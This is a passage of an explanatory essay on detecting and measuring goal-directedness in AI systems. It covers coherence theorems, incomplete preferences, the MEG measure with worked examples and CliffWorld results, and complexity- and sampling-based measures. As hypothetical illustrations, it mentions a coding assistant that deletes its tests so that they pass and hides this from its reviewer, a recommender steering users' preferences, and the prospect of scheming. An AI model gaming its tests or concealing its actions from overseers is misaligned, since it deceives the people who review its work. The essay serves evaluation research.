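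In general, the theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only for an agent indifferent between all final states. These are the policies whose inconsistent choices link every final state to every other, as the robot's choices link the three rooms. The proof needs no trades or adversaries, and it extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. However, it assumes a world without chance, and it does not hold when a system is uncertain which state it is in, as most real systems are.

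This gives coherence some content, but only by assuming that the system cares about how things end up. The robot might instead care about not moving, in which case it is achieving its goal very well. The theorem can help an evaluator rule out that a system is pursuing distant outcomes, but it can't establish that capable systems pursue them.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directedness, though it may not guarantee it. For example, a system with some weak preferences about the future will satisfy those preferences less well if its choices conflict, which gives it a reason to make its choices more consistent. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, adds the condition that the system has to be at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. The theorem doesn't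 establish how goal-directed a system is at the start or how strong the push is.

### Incomplete preferences

Shah's objection would stand even if every capable system maximised expected utility, but Thornley denies that we have good reason to expect even that. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a rough form of the result people have in mind, which is that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit any consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy. Thornley went through the theorems people usually cite and found none that proves agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

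Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Dutch book arguments do involve bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument for expected utility, does connect expected utility with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

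Thornley rejects the completeness assumption. An agent might have no preference between two things without considering them equally good. We can tell the difference by making one of them slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose a pot as soon as we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because the function would have to give both options the same number, and then a small addition to either one would break the tie.

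Preferential gaps allow a money pump too. Suppose someone has the egg and a dollar. They swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. But unlike the pizza customer, they could have refused either swap without going against their preferences.

Thornley suggests that such an agent could follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would keep the album rather than accept the egg alone. He proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last trade to the first. An agent that follows this rule is immune to every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences,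 yet it doesn't maximise expected utility.

The problem may also affect the other axioms. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity too, but Thornley points out that they all assume completeness.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once defended incomplete preferences. His example was an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which argues that a system with incomplete preferences could commit itself to more complete ones, or modify itself to have them, and do strictly better even by its original preferences. Capable systems would therefore tend to make their preferences more complete.

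Thornley replies that *Why not subagents* considers only one way of making decisions with incomplete preferences. Wentworth's agent has several utility functions and turns down a trade if any of them ranks the new option below the current one. It evaluates each trade on its own, so it can miss a sequence of trades that would leave it better off. An agent with a different decision rule need not have this problem.

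Thornley is right that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't logically require complete preferences. But this leaves open whether training produces agents that follow his rule, agents like Wentworth's, or something else. The answer may not be obvious from behaviour. In that one sequence of trades, an agent that keeps the album because of Thornley's rule behaves the same as one that considers the album and the egg with a dollar equally good. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to restart the trades several times, adding a small bonus to one option and then to the other.

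### Demand for agents

The other reason to expect goal-directed AI is that people will build it, and this reason doesn't depend on any theorem. Companies want to delegate whole jobs. Specifying every step is much of the work, so it is easier for a customer to specify the outcome and let the system find the steps. A program that repairs faulty software, for example, has to notice when its first repair fails and try something else. Knowing a system's goal also makes some predictions easier. A spectator can be confident that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves.

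Commercial demand may still be for much less goal-directedness than threats such as scheming require. Someone who asks an assistant to book a trip wants it to deal with a cancelled flight, but gains nothing if it pursues its own objectives next month. In a later essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace similarly argues that economic pressure towards systems that behave somewhat like agents is not necessarily pressure towards systems that consistently maximise a utility function.

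### Training on long tasks

Developers might also produce goal-directedness without intending to. A language model learning to predict text receives feedback on every *token*, or small piece of text, so a passage of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 corrections. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the model might write just as much but receive a single score at the end, based for instance on whether a program passes its tests. This kind of feedback favours whatever behaviour achieves the result.

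Training also discourages waste. If the earlier mouse, three moves from its cheese, first walks in a four-move loop, its return falls from 0.81 to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Training will tend to remove the loop even though nobody is offering the mouse bad trades. Shah's proof still shows that walking in loops is optimal for some utility function, but a mouse with that utility function would do badly in training.

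This is a better reason to expect goal-directedness than the theorems provide. But it is limited, because training removes only waste that lowers reward in the training situations. A mouse that always trains in the same maze can earn full reward by memorising the route, like the maze policy that got stuck when it started from a new square. Varied tasks make memorisation harder and should favour more flexible behaviour.

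Xu and Rivera see a possible advantage in turning a model into an agent only after it has learned from text. By then it might already understand what people want, so the reward wouldn't have to describe human preferences in every situation. Even if they are right, reinforcement learning could add an unintended goal along with the intended one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more sceptical that training produces the kind of goals that safety researchers fear. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they respond to the claim that scheming is likely because so many possible goals would lead to it. They point out that a similar argument would predict that neural networks almost always fail on new data, because the great majority of functions that fit the training data fail elsewhere, yet in practice networks often generalise well. Belrose and Pope also doubt that training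 installs a goal in a separate "slot" from which the network works out what to do, since the network could learn useful behaviour more directly.

If they are right, success on long tasks does not justify inferring a single internal goal. But a network without a goal slot can still be goal-directed in Dennett's sense, or in the messy way that Carlsmith expects. Their argument therefore counts more against confident predictions of scheming than against the weaker claim that training on long tasks makes behaviour more goal-directed.

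Recent experiments give some support to both sides. Brown and Young's maze agents had consistent preferences, which fits the view that reinforcement learning produces coherence as a by-product, although those agents were small and very narrowly trained. But Everitt and colleagues found that most language models did not use their full ability, which suggests that a model can become capable of a task without becoming fully directed at it.

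Neither experiment isolates the effect of training on long tasks. A direct test would compare one language model before and after such training, measuring what it can do separately from how much of that ability it uses. If only its ability rose, the training would have made it more competent but no more goal-directed. The test should also include tasks unlike those in training, and some in which the benefit of a choice comes only much later, because a model could learn to pursue the result of the current task and nothing beyond it.

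## Testing whether a system pursues a suspected goal

An evaluator often already suspects a particular goal, such as that the mouse is after the cheese or that a coding assistant is trying to make its tests pass by any means. MacDermott and colleagues presented a measure for such cases, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. MEG measures how well the suspected goal fits the system's behavior by comparing predictions based on that goal with random guesses.

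Much of the mathematics comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which researchers observe behaviour and search for the reward function that best explains it. That search produces a best-fitting reward function even for aimless behaviour, and MEG measures how well that function fits.

### The procedure

Computing MEG takes five steps:

1. Choose the variables: the system's decisions, what it observes before each one, and the outcomes it might care about.
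2. State a utility function that scores those outcomes.
3. For each level of expected utility that some policy can attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
4. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
5. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

In the third step, MEG considers every level of success because a goal doesn't determine how skilfully a system pursues it. If MEG considered only perfect optimisers, a single wrong turn would rule out the cheese hypothesis. At each level, there are usually many possible policies. For example, a mouse can get the cheese 80% of the time by succeeding equally often on both sides, or by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right. The second policy includes a bias towards the left that wanting cheese doesn't explain. MEG avoids adding assumptions of this kind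 by choosing the most random policy, meaning the one with the highest *entropy*.

When there is only one decision, the most random policy at each level has a simple form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]), summed over all available actions d′

Here s is what the system observes, d is an action and E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that action. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random. As β rises, it chooses better actions more reliably, and at infinity it always chooses the best. When β is negative, the policy favours worse actions. MacDermott and colleagues call policies of this kind *soft-optimal*.

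Moving from one level of expected utility to another just means changing β, so the whole measure comes down to finding the best β:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n))], summed over the system's decisions

The first logarithm scores the soft-optimal policy's prediction of each action. The second does the same for a random guess among n available actions. E_π is the average over what the system does.

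### The mouse, worked through

The three variables in the original example are the cheese's position, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. Utility is again +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

With these utilities, the best prediction comes from the β that satisfies

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8

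This gives exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) The policy with this β has the same expected utility as the mouse, 0.6. Its average score as a predictor is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, so the prediction is certain and correct. It scores log 1 = 0, and MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

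We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If the mouse gets the cheese in 8 trials out of 10, the soft-optimal policy makes that sequence of results about seven times as probable as random movement does. If it gets the cheese in all 10, an optimal policy makes the results 1,024 times as probable as random movement does.

The same arithmetic gives scores for other mice and for a rival hypothesis, that the mouse wants to be on the left:

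| Behaviour | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, but assuming that it is pursuing cheese doesn't help predict its moves. Because MEG measures how much a suspected goal helps predict behaviour, it could be used to detect a misgeneralised goal, such as that of Langosco and colleagues' mouse, which ran to the corner where the cheese used to be. While the cheese was always in the corner, "it is pursuing the cheese" and "it is pursuing the corner" would have scored about the same. The scores would have separated only after the experimenters moved the cheese.

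The mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues use the unsigned score for simplicity, but note that one could make it negative whenever a system does worse than chance. To tell whether a system seeks or avoids an outcome, an evaluator should check the sign of β as well as the score.

### Scale, limits and influence

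Utility functions have no natural units, so doubling every utility should not change how goal-directed a system looks. Inverse reinforcement learning methods can violate this requirement if one inserts a chosen utility function and fixes β at 1. For the mouse that always reaches the cheese, the prediction then scores −0.13. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 raises the score to −0.018, which makes the mouse look more goal-directed. MEG avoids this problem because the best-fitting β changes to compensate. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score at 0.19. Because β depends on the units, it does not measure goal-directedness by itself.

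MEG is never negative, because random guessing is always one of the available soft-optimal policies. The highest possible score is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A system reaches this score if it follows the only optimal policy. The maximum is log 2, or about 0.69, for one choice between two moves, and 10 × log 4, or about 13.9, for ten choices among four moves. Raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable, because more evidence can be collected in a longer task.

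A system also scores zero for any outcome that it cannot affect. The mouse that always reaches the cheese moves left exactly when the cheese is on the left, but it has no influence on where the cheese starts. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility for the cheese's starting position. The policy with the highest entropy is to move at random, so MEG is zero.

By the same reasoning, MEG gives a score of zero to a constant utility function, which scores everything equally. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that any system is optimal for such a function, so the function makes no false predictions but also no informative ones.

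Rajcic and Søgaard test this property with odd cases. In one, a stone that cannot move might want cheese. In another, a mouse is in a grid where every move takes it into a black hole, so moving at random looks the same as trying to reach the black hole. They say that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models its influence. In fact, the formula gives zero under any causal diagram, as long as every move leads to the same utility. Their more telling point is that zero is also the highest possible score in these cases. The mouse might want to be in the black hole, but no behaviour could reveal it. A score of zero means that the chosen variables provide no evidence of the goal, which is weaker than evidence that the system lacks it.

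### Testing many utility functions at once

Sometimes an evaluator suspects that a system cares about something without knowing what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The evaluator can then test a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score:

MEG over the class = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π)

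If the only outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try. One assigns higher utility to getting the cheese, one to not getting it, and one assigns equal utility to both. If the outcome can take many values, there are far more possible utility functions, and a neural network can represent a large class of them.

Enlarging the class can only raise the score, so a fair comparison between two systems has to use the same class for both. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems and human override, stresses that a high score shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that this objective is the agent's own.

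### Goals that lie further off

A recommender might influence its users this week so that they stay subscribed next year. Waiting a year to test for this would be impractical, but a theorem about what MacDermott and colleagues call *pseudo-terminal goals* can help.

Suppose the mouse chooses between two doors. One leads to a larder, which has cheese in it 90% of the time, and the other leads to an empty room. The mouse's utility is +1 for eating and −1 for going hungry. Being in the larder then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and being in the empty room has a utility of −1. If we use these two numbers as a utility function for rooms, we get the same predictions about the mouse as we did from the original utility function for meals.

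In general, let S be a set of variables such that, once we know S, the decisions D tell us nothing more about the later outcome T. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

where each side is the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. A system that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, if tomorrow's state carries all of the system's influence on next week's.

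If the cheese can be on either side, S needs to include more than the mouse's final position. The mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 for cheese but zero for position, because it ends up on each side half the time. Adding the cheese's location to S restores the score to 0.69. Similarly, an assistant that follows instructions may produce a poem for one user and a spreadsheet for the next, so it will look aimless unless the evaluator includes the instruction among the outcome variables.

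The inequality also works in only one direction. An evaluator who finds no goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state can rule out goal-directedness towards next week's, as far as MEG can detect it. But a high score for tomorrow's state does not show whether the system is pursuing anything later. For example, a mouse may go to the larder simply because it likes the larder.

### From one move to many

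In a maze, the value of a move depends on the moves that follow it. The formula for a soft-optimal policy stays the same, except that a quantity called the *soft Q-function* replaces the immediate expected utility. It starts with the utility expected at the last step and works backwards:

Q_t(d | s) = E[U_t + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′ | s′))]

Here s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions d′ available there. The logarithm and sum act as a softened maximum. If β is large, the value of the next state is close to the value of its best action. If β is smaller, the calculation also accounts for the worse actions the policy will sometimes take later.

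To find the right β, the algorithm compares the system's expected utility with that of the current soft-optimal policy. It then changes β in proportion to the difference, raising it if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse. For the 80% mouse, whose expected utility is 0.6, a search that starts at 0 and moves by the full difference goes to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, and settles at log 2, or about 0.69. Prediction quality has only one peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

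For a class of utility functions, the algorithm adjusts the utility function and β together. If a neural network represents the class, the search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so the result would be only a lower bound on the true score.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. For the known-utility test, they used the environment's reward function as the suspected goal. For the unknown-utility test, they searched over utility functions of the agent's position, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

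One experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. For each size, they measured a policy that was optimal for that reward function:

| Goal squares | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All four policies were optimal, but known-utility MEG was between 43% and 56% lower for the larger goals than for a single square. Larger goals are easier, so more policies do well on them, and doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. However, the score rose again from three squares to four.

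Unknown-utility MEG stayed between 32 and 36. Even with four goal squares, the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its movements better than the true reward function does, so the best-fitting goal here is narrower than the one the policy was built to achieve.

This lends some support to another objection from Rajcic and Søgaard, that behaviour which fits one description of a goal often fits others. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In CliffWorld, MEG is higher for the narrow description because it predicts behaviour more precisely. An evaluator could test that description by blocking the nearest goal squares and seeing whether the agent goes to the others.

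In the single-square case, the search found a best score of only 34.3. The actual best score over the whole class should be at least about 37.8, because the network should be able to represent the true reward function at least approximately. The gap is consistent with the warning that the algorithm gives a lower bound, and it shows that this bound can be noticeably too low even in a grid of 40 squares.

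In the other experiment, the agent chose a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise:

| Probability of a random action (ε) | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as a sensible measure should. But the known-utility score is surprisingly low even in the first row. The optimal policy for one goal square scored 37.8, and making a tenth of the actions random seems to remove nearly all of that.

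A likely reason is that MEG fits the agent's behavior with a soft-optimal policy, which makes a mistake less often the more utility it would lose. With a high β, such a policy almost never steps off a cliff. An agent that makes mistakes at random steps off the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. A few such steps are so improbable under a high β that the best fit is a policy not much better than random. The neural network has more freedom because it can find a utility function under which those mistakes lose less utility.

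The experimenters designed this agent to follow the reward function and then added noise, yet it scored 2.4 for the assigned goal and 26.1 for the best alternative. A safety evaluator could misread that gap as evidence of a hidden goal. Before drawing that conclusion, an evaluator should check whether the utility function behind the higher score favours a different outcome or only does not penalise the agent's mistakes.

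### Choosing the outcome variables

The result depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator chooses in the first step. In the extreme case where the outcome is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's twitching robot counted as a perfect maximiser. MEG has no built-in penalty for complicated utility functions, so the evaluator has to guard against such goals by leaving actions out of the outcomes.

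The table of mice above contains a mild case of this mistake. Each mouse makes only one move, so being on the left is the same as moving left. The score of 0.69 for the mouse that always goes left therefore only describes what it did. To test whether being on the left is its goal, an evaluator would have to start it from different squares, including some where it must first move right to get around a wall.

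A language model acts by producing text, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal little. A better test measures goal-directedness towards the text's effects. For the coding assistant that deleted its tests, the evaluator might record whether the remaining tests pass and whether the program works. If the assistant repeatedly deletes tests, the hypothesis that its goal is passing tests should predict its choices better than the hypothesis that its goal is a working program.

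MEG may be misleadingly low if the evaluator leaves out an important variable, for example if the assistant is trying to keep its reviewer from noticing the deletion and nobody records what the reviewer notices. The score can also depend on whether the evaluator records only pass or fail or counts how many tests passed, and on whether the assistant's decisions are divided into single keystrokes or into larger actions such as "edit the program" and "delete a test". Random keystrokes would be a very poor baseline, since almost any competent behaviour differs from them. Larger actions make the comparison more informative, but the evaluator has to decide what they are.

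MEG also depends on what the evaluator treats as the system's observations. The mouse with a blocked nose finds the cheese on 60% of trials. If the evaluator models the mouse as observing the cheese's true position, MEG is only 0.02. If the evaluator instead models it as observing a smell that is right 60% of the time, and the mouse always follows the smell, then it is making the best use of the information it has, and MEG is the full 0.69.

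Everitt and colleagues count MEG among the measures that fail to separate goal-directedness from capability. The blocked-nose example shows that MEG can account for a limit on what a system perceives if the evaluator knows about the limit and includes it in the model. A limit on reasoning is harder to include. A language model may have all the information it needs but be unable to work out the best plan, and it would then get a low MEG score even if it was using all its ability to pursue the goal.

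### Access and cost

Computing MEG requires a record of what the system does and a way to find out what other policies would have led to. Logs can supply the record, but the evaluator can construct the soft-optimal policies only by trying policies in the environment or in a good simulation of it. This is easy in a gridworld. For an assistant that trades shares or answers customers, someone would have to simulate the market or the customers, and errors in the simulation would carry over into the score.

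Short records also tend to inflate the score. A mouse that moves at random should score zero, but if it happens to reach the cheese in 7 trials out of 10, the formula gives 0.08. The risk is greater with a large class of utility functions, because one of them is more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

The computation also grows quickly, because the algorithm has to work out a value for every action in every state. CliffWorld has 40 states, but adding 20 on/off switches would give it about 42 million. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and acknowledge that larger problems may be intractable. Estimating the values from samples would reduce the computation, but it would make the lower bound for an unknown utility function approximate.

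MEG is also harder to apply when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that each respond to the other's move. MEG assumes that causes run in one direction, but each mouse's decision depends on the other's. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, an evaluator can treat it as part of the environment. If both keep adapting, the evaluator needs game theory, which requires its own assumptions and much more computation.

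Finally, a score may not hold outside the situations in which the evaluator measured it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in new environments.

### Use since 2024

Researchers seem to have cited MEG more often than they have computed it. For language models, Everitt and colleagues chose a different measure, which compares a model's performance with what its abilities should allow. Jørgensen and colleagues extended the underlying idea from individuals to groups. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. One of their examples is a common kind of reinforcement learning system in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward. The actor maximises the critic's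 prediction and the critic minimises its own error. Neither maximises the reward, but together they act as if they did, so testing each component separately for reward-seeking would miss this behaviour.

Arghal and colleagues cite MEG in their study of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, but they instead measured how often its moves in a grid were optimal and how far its choices diverged from those of an optimal policy. These measures are easier to calculate than MEG because they require only one reference policy. Both worsened on larger grids and on grids with more walls. This result is hard to interpret because the model would diverge more from the optimal policy if it pursued the target less strongly or if it was less able to find the best route.

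One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how MEG might work on a language model. They built grids with two equally short routes to the target and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Suppose we treat the route as a single decision between two options, with a utility of +1 for getting the key and −1 for not getting it. The score is then

0.673 × log 0.673 + 0.327 × log 0.327 + log 2 = 0.06

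out of a possible 0.69. This is weak evidence per run that the model was after the key, though it would add up over many runs. It is also a simplification, since the model failed to reach the target in more than a quarter of the runs and may not always have followed either route cleanly. An evaluator would also need to know how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it. If that figure were also about 67%, the key would explain nothing.

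## Testing for goal-directedness when the goal is unknown

An evaluator may not know which goal to test for. For example, an assistant may behave oddly across many tasks without any one outcome standing out, so the evaluator has to test whether it is pursuing any goal at all. Every deterministic policy maximises some utility function, so the test is only informative if it restricts what counts as a goal. Unknown-utility MEG considers only utility functions over a chosen set of outcome variables. Other tests check whether the behaviour looks like the pursuit of a simple goal.

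### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea of stances into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the best description of it is a rule that gives an output for each input, and an *agent* if the best description is a goal that its outputs serve.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, and supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an agent on this definition even when it runs without search, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the very long list of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

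The calculation starts from two sums like those that Langosco and colleagues later used to tell goal misgeneralisation from other failures. M_g is the average probability of the system's path over all possible goals, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand, and M_d is the same for all possible devices. If "agent" and "device" started out equally likely, then

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

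Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, each of which is a possible goal. An agent takes a best step towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and a different step with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead. There are 24 possible combinations of these and four responses to each, which gives about 280 trillion deterministic devices.

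Suppose the triangle, already moving right, takes ten more steps along a corridor towards the magenta balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. Averaged over ε, an agent whose goal is the magenta balloon takes these steps with probability 1/11. The other goals add almost nothing, and each goal has a weight of 1/4, so M_g is 1/44. A device faces the same situation ten times, and averaged over all devices, the probability that it takes these ten steps is 1/286. The triangle is therefore an agent with probability 0.87. If all four balloons were behind it and it took the same ten steps, the probability that it is an agent would be 0.0004.

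The paper's own paths were longer:

| Behaviour | Better hypothesis | How many times more probable it makes the path |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been very unlikely to get there.

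The random triangle shows a limit of comparing only two hypotheses. The method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but neither hypothesis fits it well. A model that gives each move a probability of 1/4 would make the triangle's path about 20 times more probable than the device hypothesis does.

The verdict also depends on which kinds of agents the evaluator considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for the green one. Orseau and colleagues found that the evidence favored the device hypothesis by a factor of about a trillion if agents had to keep a single goal, but favored the agent hypothesis by a factor of about 700 trillion if agents could occasionally switch goals. They also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, though they acknowledged that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls.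 Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation never compared that goal with the simple rule.

Adding more hypotheses creates a different problem, because if the devices include every possible computer program, some of them will plan a route to a balloon. The agent description's advantage over the device description is then limited to the length of the planner's code, however long the evaluator watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the computing time they need. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so their penalty might make everything look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They accept that these choices make the answer depend on the observer, and think it should.

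### Simple goals and complicated behaviour

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, uses complexity more directly. Her measure is high when a simple goal would take a complicated policy to achieve. Xu and Rivera write it as

g(π) = max over u and M of [min K(π′) − K(u, M)]

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by the utility function u. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces something, and M encodes the system's prior beliefs about the world.

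If a goal and a set of beliefs take 200 bits to write down, and the shortest program that achieves the goal as well as the system does takes 5,000 bits, the system scores at least 4,800. Trivial goals, such as the twitching robot's, give a score of about zero because they are no shorter than the behaviour they explain. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

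Nobody can compute this measure in general. Finding the shortest program for a behaviour would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop, and no algorithm can determine that for all programs. The evaluator would also have to search every computable utility function and every set of prior beliefs.

A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests, without claiming a proof, that the measure could also give very agentic programs low scores, because explicit optimisation algorithms are short. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation needs little more than the rules of chess and a few lines of code. It would take far too long to run, so a measure that also counted computing time might give more sensible scores.

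### Sampling random goals

In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) proposed a measure they could estimate, which they called coherence. It is how much more often a policy turns up when someone picks a goal at random and solves for the best policy than when someone picks a policy at random. Xu and Rivera developed the idea into a measure of goal-directedness, which they presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop.

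They generate policies in three ways:

- *Uniform policy sampling* picks a random action for each state.
- *Uniform reward sampling* draws every reward at random between −1 and 1, then finds an optimal policy for those rewards.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* draws random rewards for only some states or transitions, sets the rest to about zero, and then finds an optimal policy.

A sparse reward function is shorter to write down, so Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a proxy for simplicity. They also expect sparse rewards to produce far-sighted policies, because a rare reward may be many steps away.

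The basic score is

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies)

A score of 1 means that choosing a goal first doesn't change how likely the policy is. The evaluator can also put sparse rewards in the numerator and compare them with random policies or ordinary random rewards.

Counting how often a policy appears is impractical except in very small environments. Ten states and four actions give more than a million policies. Small changes to the rewards can also change which policy is optimal. If two equally good paths lead to a reward, adding a tiny bonus to one path makes every policy that takes the other path suboptimal.

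Xu and Rivera therefore train a classifier, a model that sorts examples into groups. They generate equal numbers of policies from random rewards and at random, and the classifier learns to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from random rewards. By Bayes' rule,

p = P(π | random rewards) / [P(π | random rewards) + P(π | random policies)]

and rearranging gives G(π) = p / (1 − p). A policy that the classifier considers 80% likely to come from random rewards scores 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

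The conversion magnifies errors when the two groups are easy to tell apart. If a classifier outputs 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99, the score is 999 instead of 99. Xu and Rivera suggest using intermediate groups to reduce this error. For example, they would compare sparse rewards with ordinary random rewards, then ordinary random rewards with random policies, and multiply the two ratios.

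The full method also samples near-optimal policies, for instance by stopping training early.

### An example with two states

A world with two states is small enough that we can calculate G exactly. Suppose a robot is in state A or state B, and at each step it can stay or switch. It has four possible policies: go to A and stay there, go to B and stay there, always switch, or never move. Uniform policy sampling picks each a quarter of the time.

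In the first case, each of the two states gets a random reward, and the only optimal policy is to go to the better state and stay there. Each state is better half the time, so "go to A and stay" is optimal with probability 1/2. A random policy has a 1/4 chance of being "go to A and stay", so that policy scores 1/2 divided by 1/4, which is 2. "Go to B and stay" also scores 2. Always switching and never moving are never optimal, so they score 0.

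A perfect classifier gives the same result. Among 1,000 policies from random rewards and 1,000 random policies, "go to A and stay" appears about 500 times in the first group and 250 times in the second. The classifier's probability p that this policy came from the first group is therefore 500/750, or 2/3, and p / (1 − p) is 2.

Now put the random rewards on the transitions, so that staying at A, staying at B, moving from A to B and moving from B to A each have their own reward. If both moves are worth 1 and staying is worth −1, always switching is optimal. If the values are the other way round, never moving is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of the "go and stay" policies is optimal for about 34% of reward functions, always switching for 29% and never moving for 3%. Dividing by 25% gives the middle column of this table:

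| Policy | Rewards on both states | Rewards on all four transitions | Reward on one random transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 2 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Go to B and stay | 2 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Never move | 0 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

When the evaluator changes where the rewards are placed, always switching goes from the lowest possible score to slightly above average, although the robot's behavior is the same. This choice determines whether a robot that keeps moving back and forth can have a goal. Xu and Rivera define their measure with rewards on transitions, but their largest reinforcement learning experiment put rewards on states, so scores from the two settings aren't comparable.

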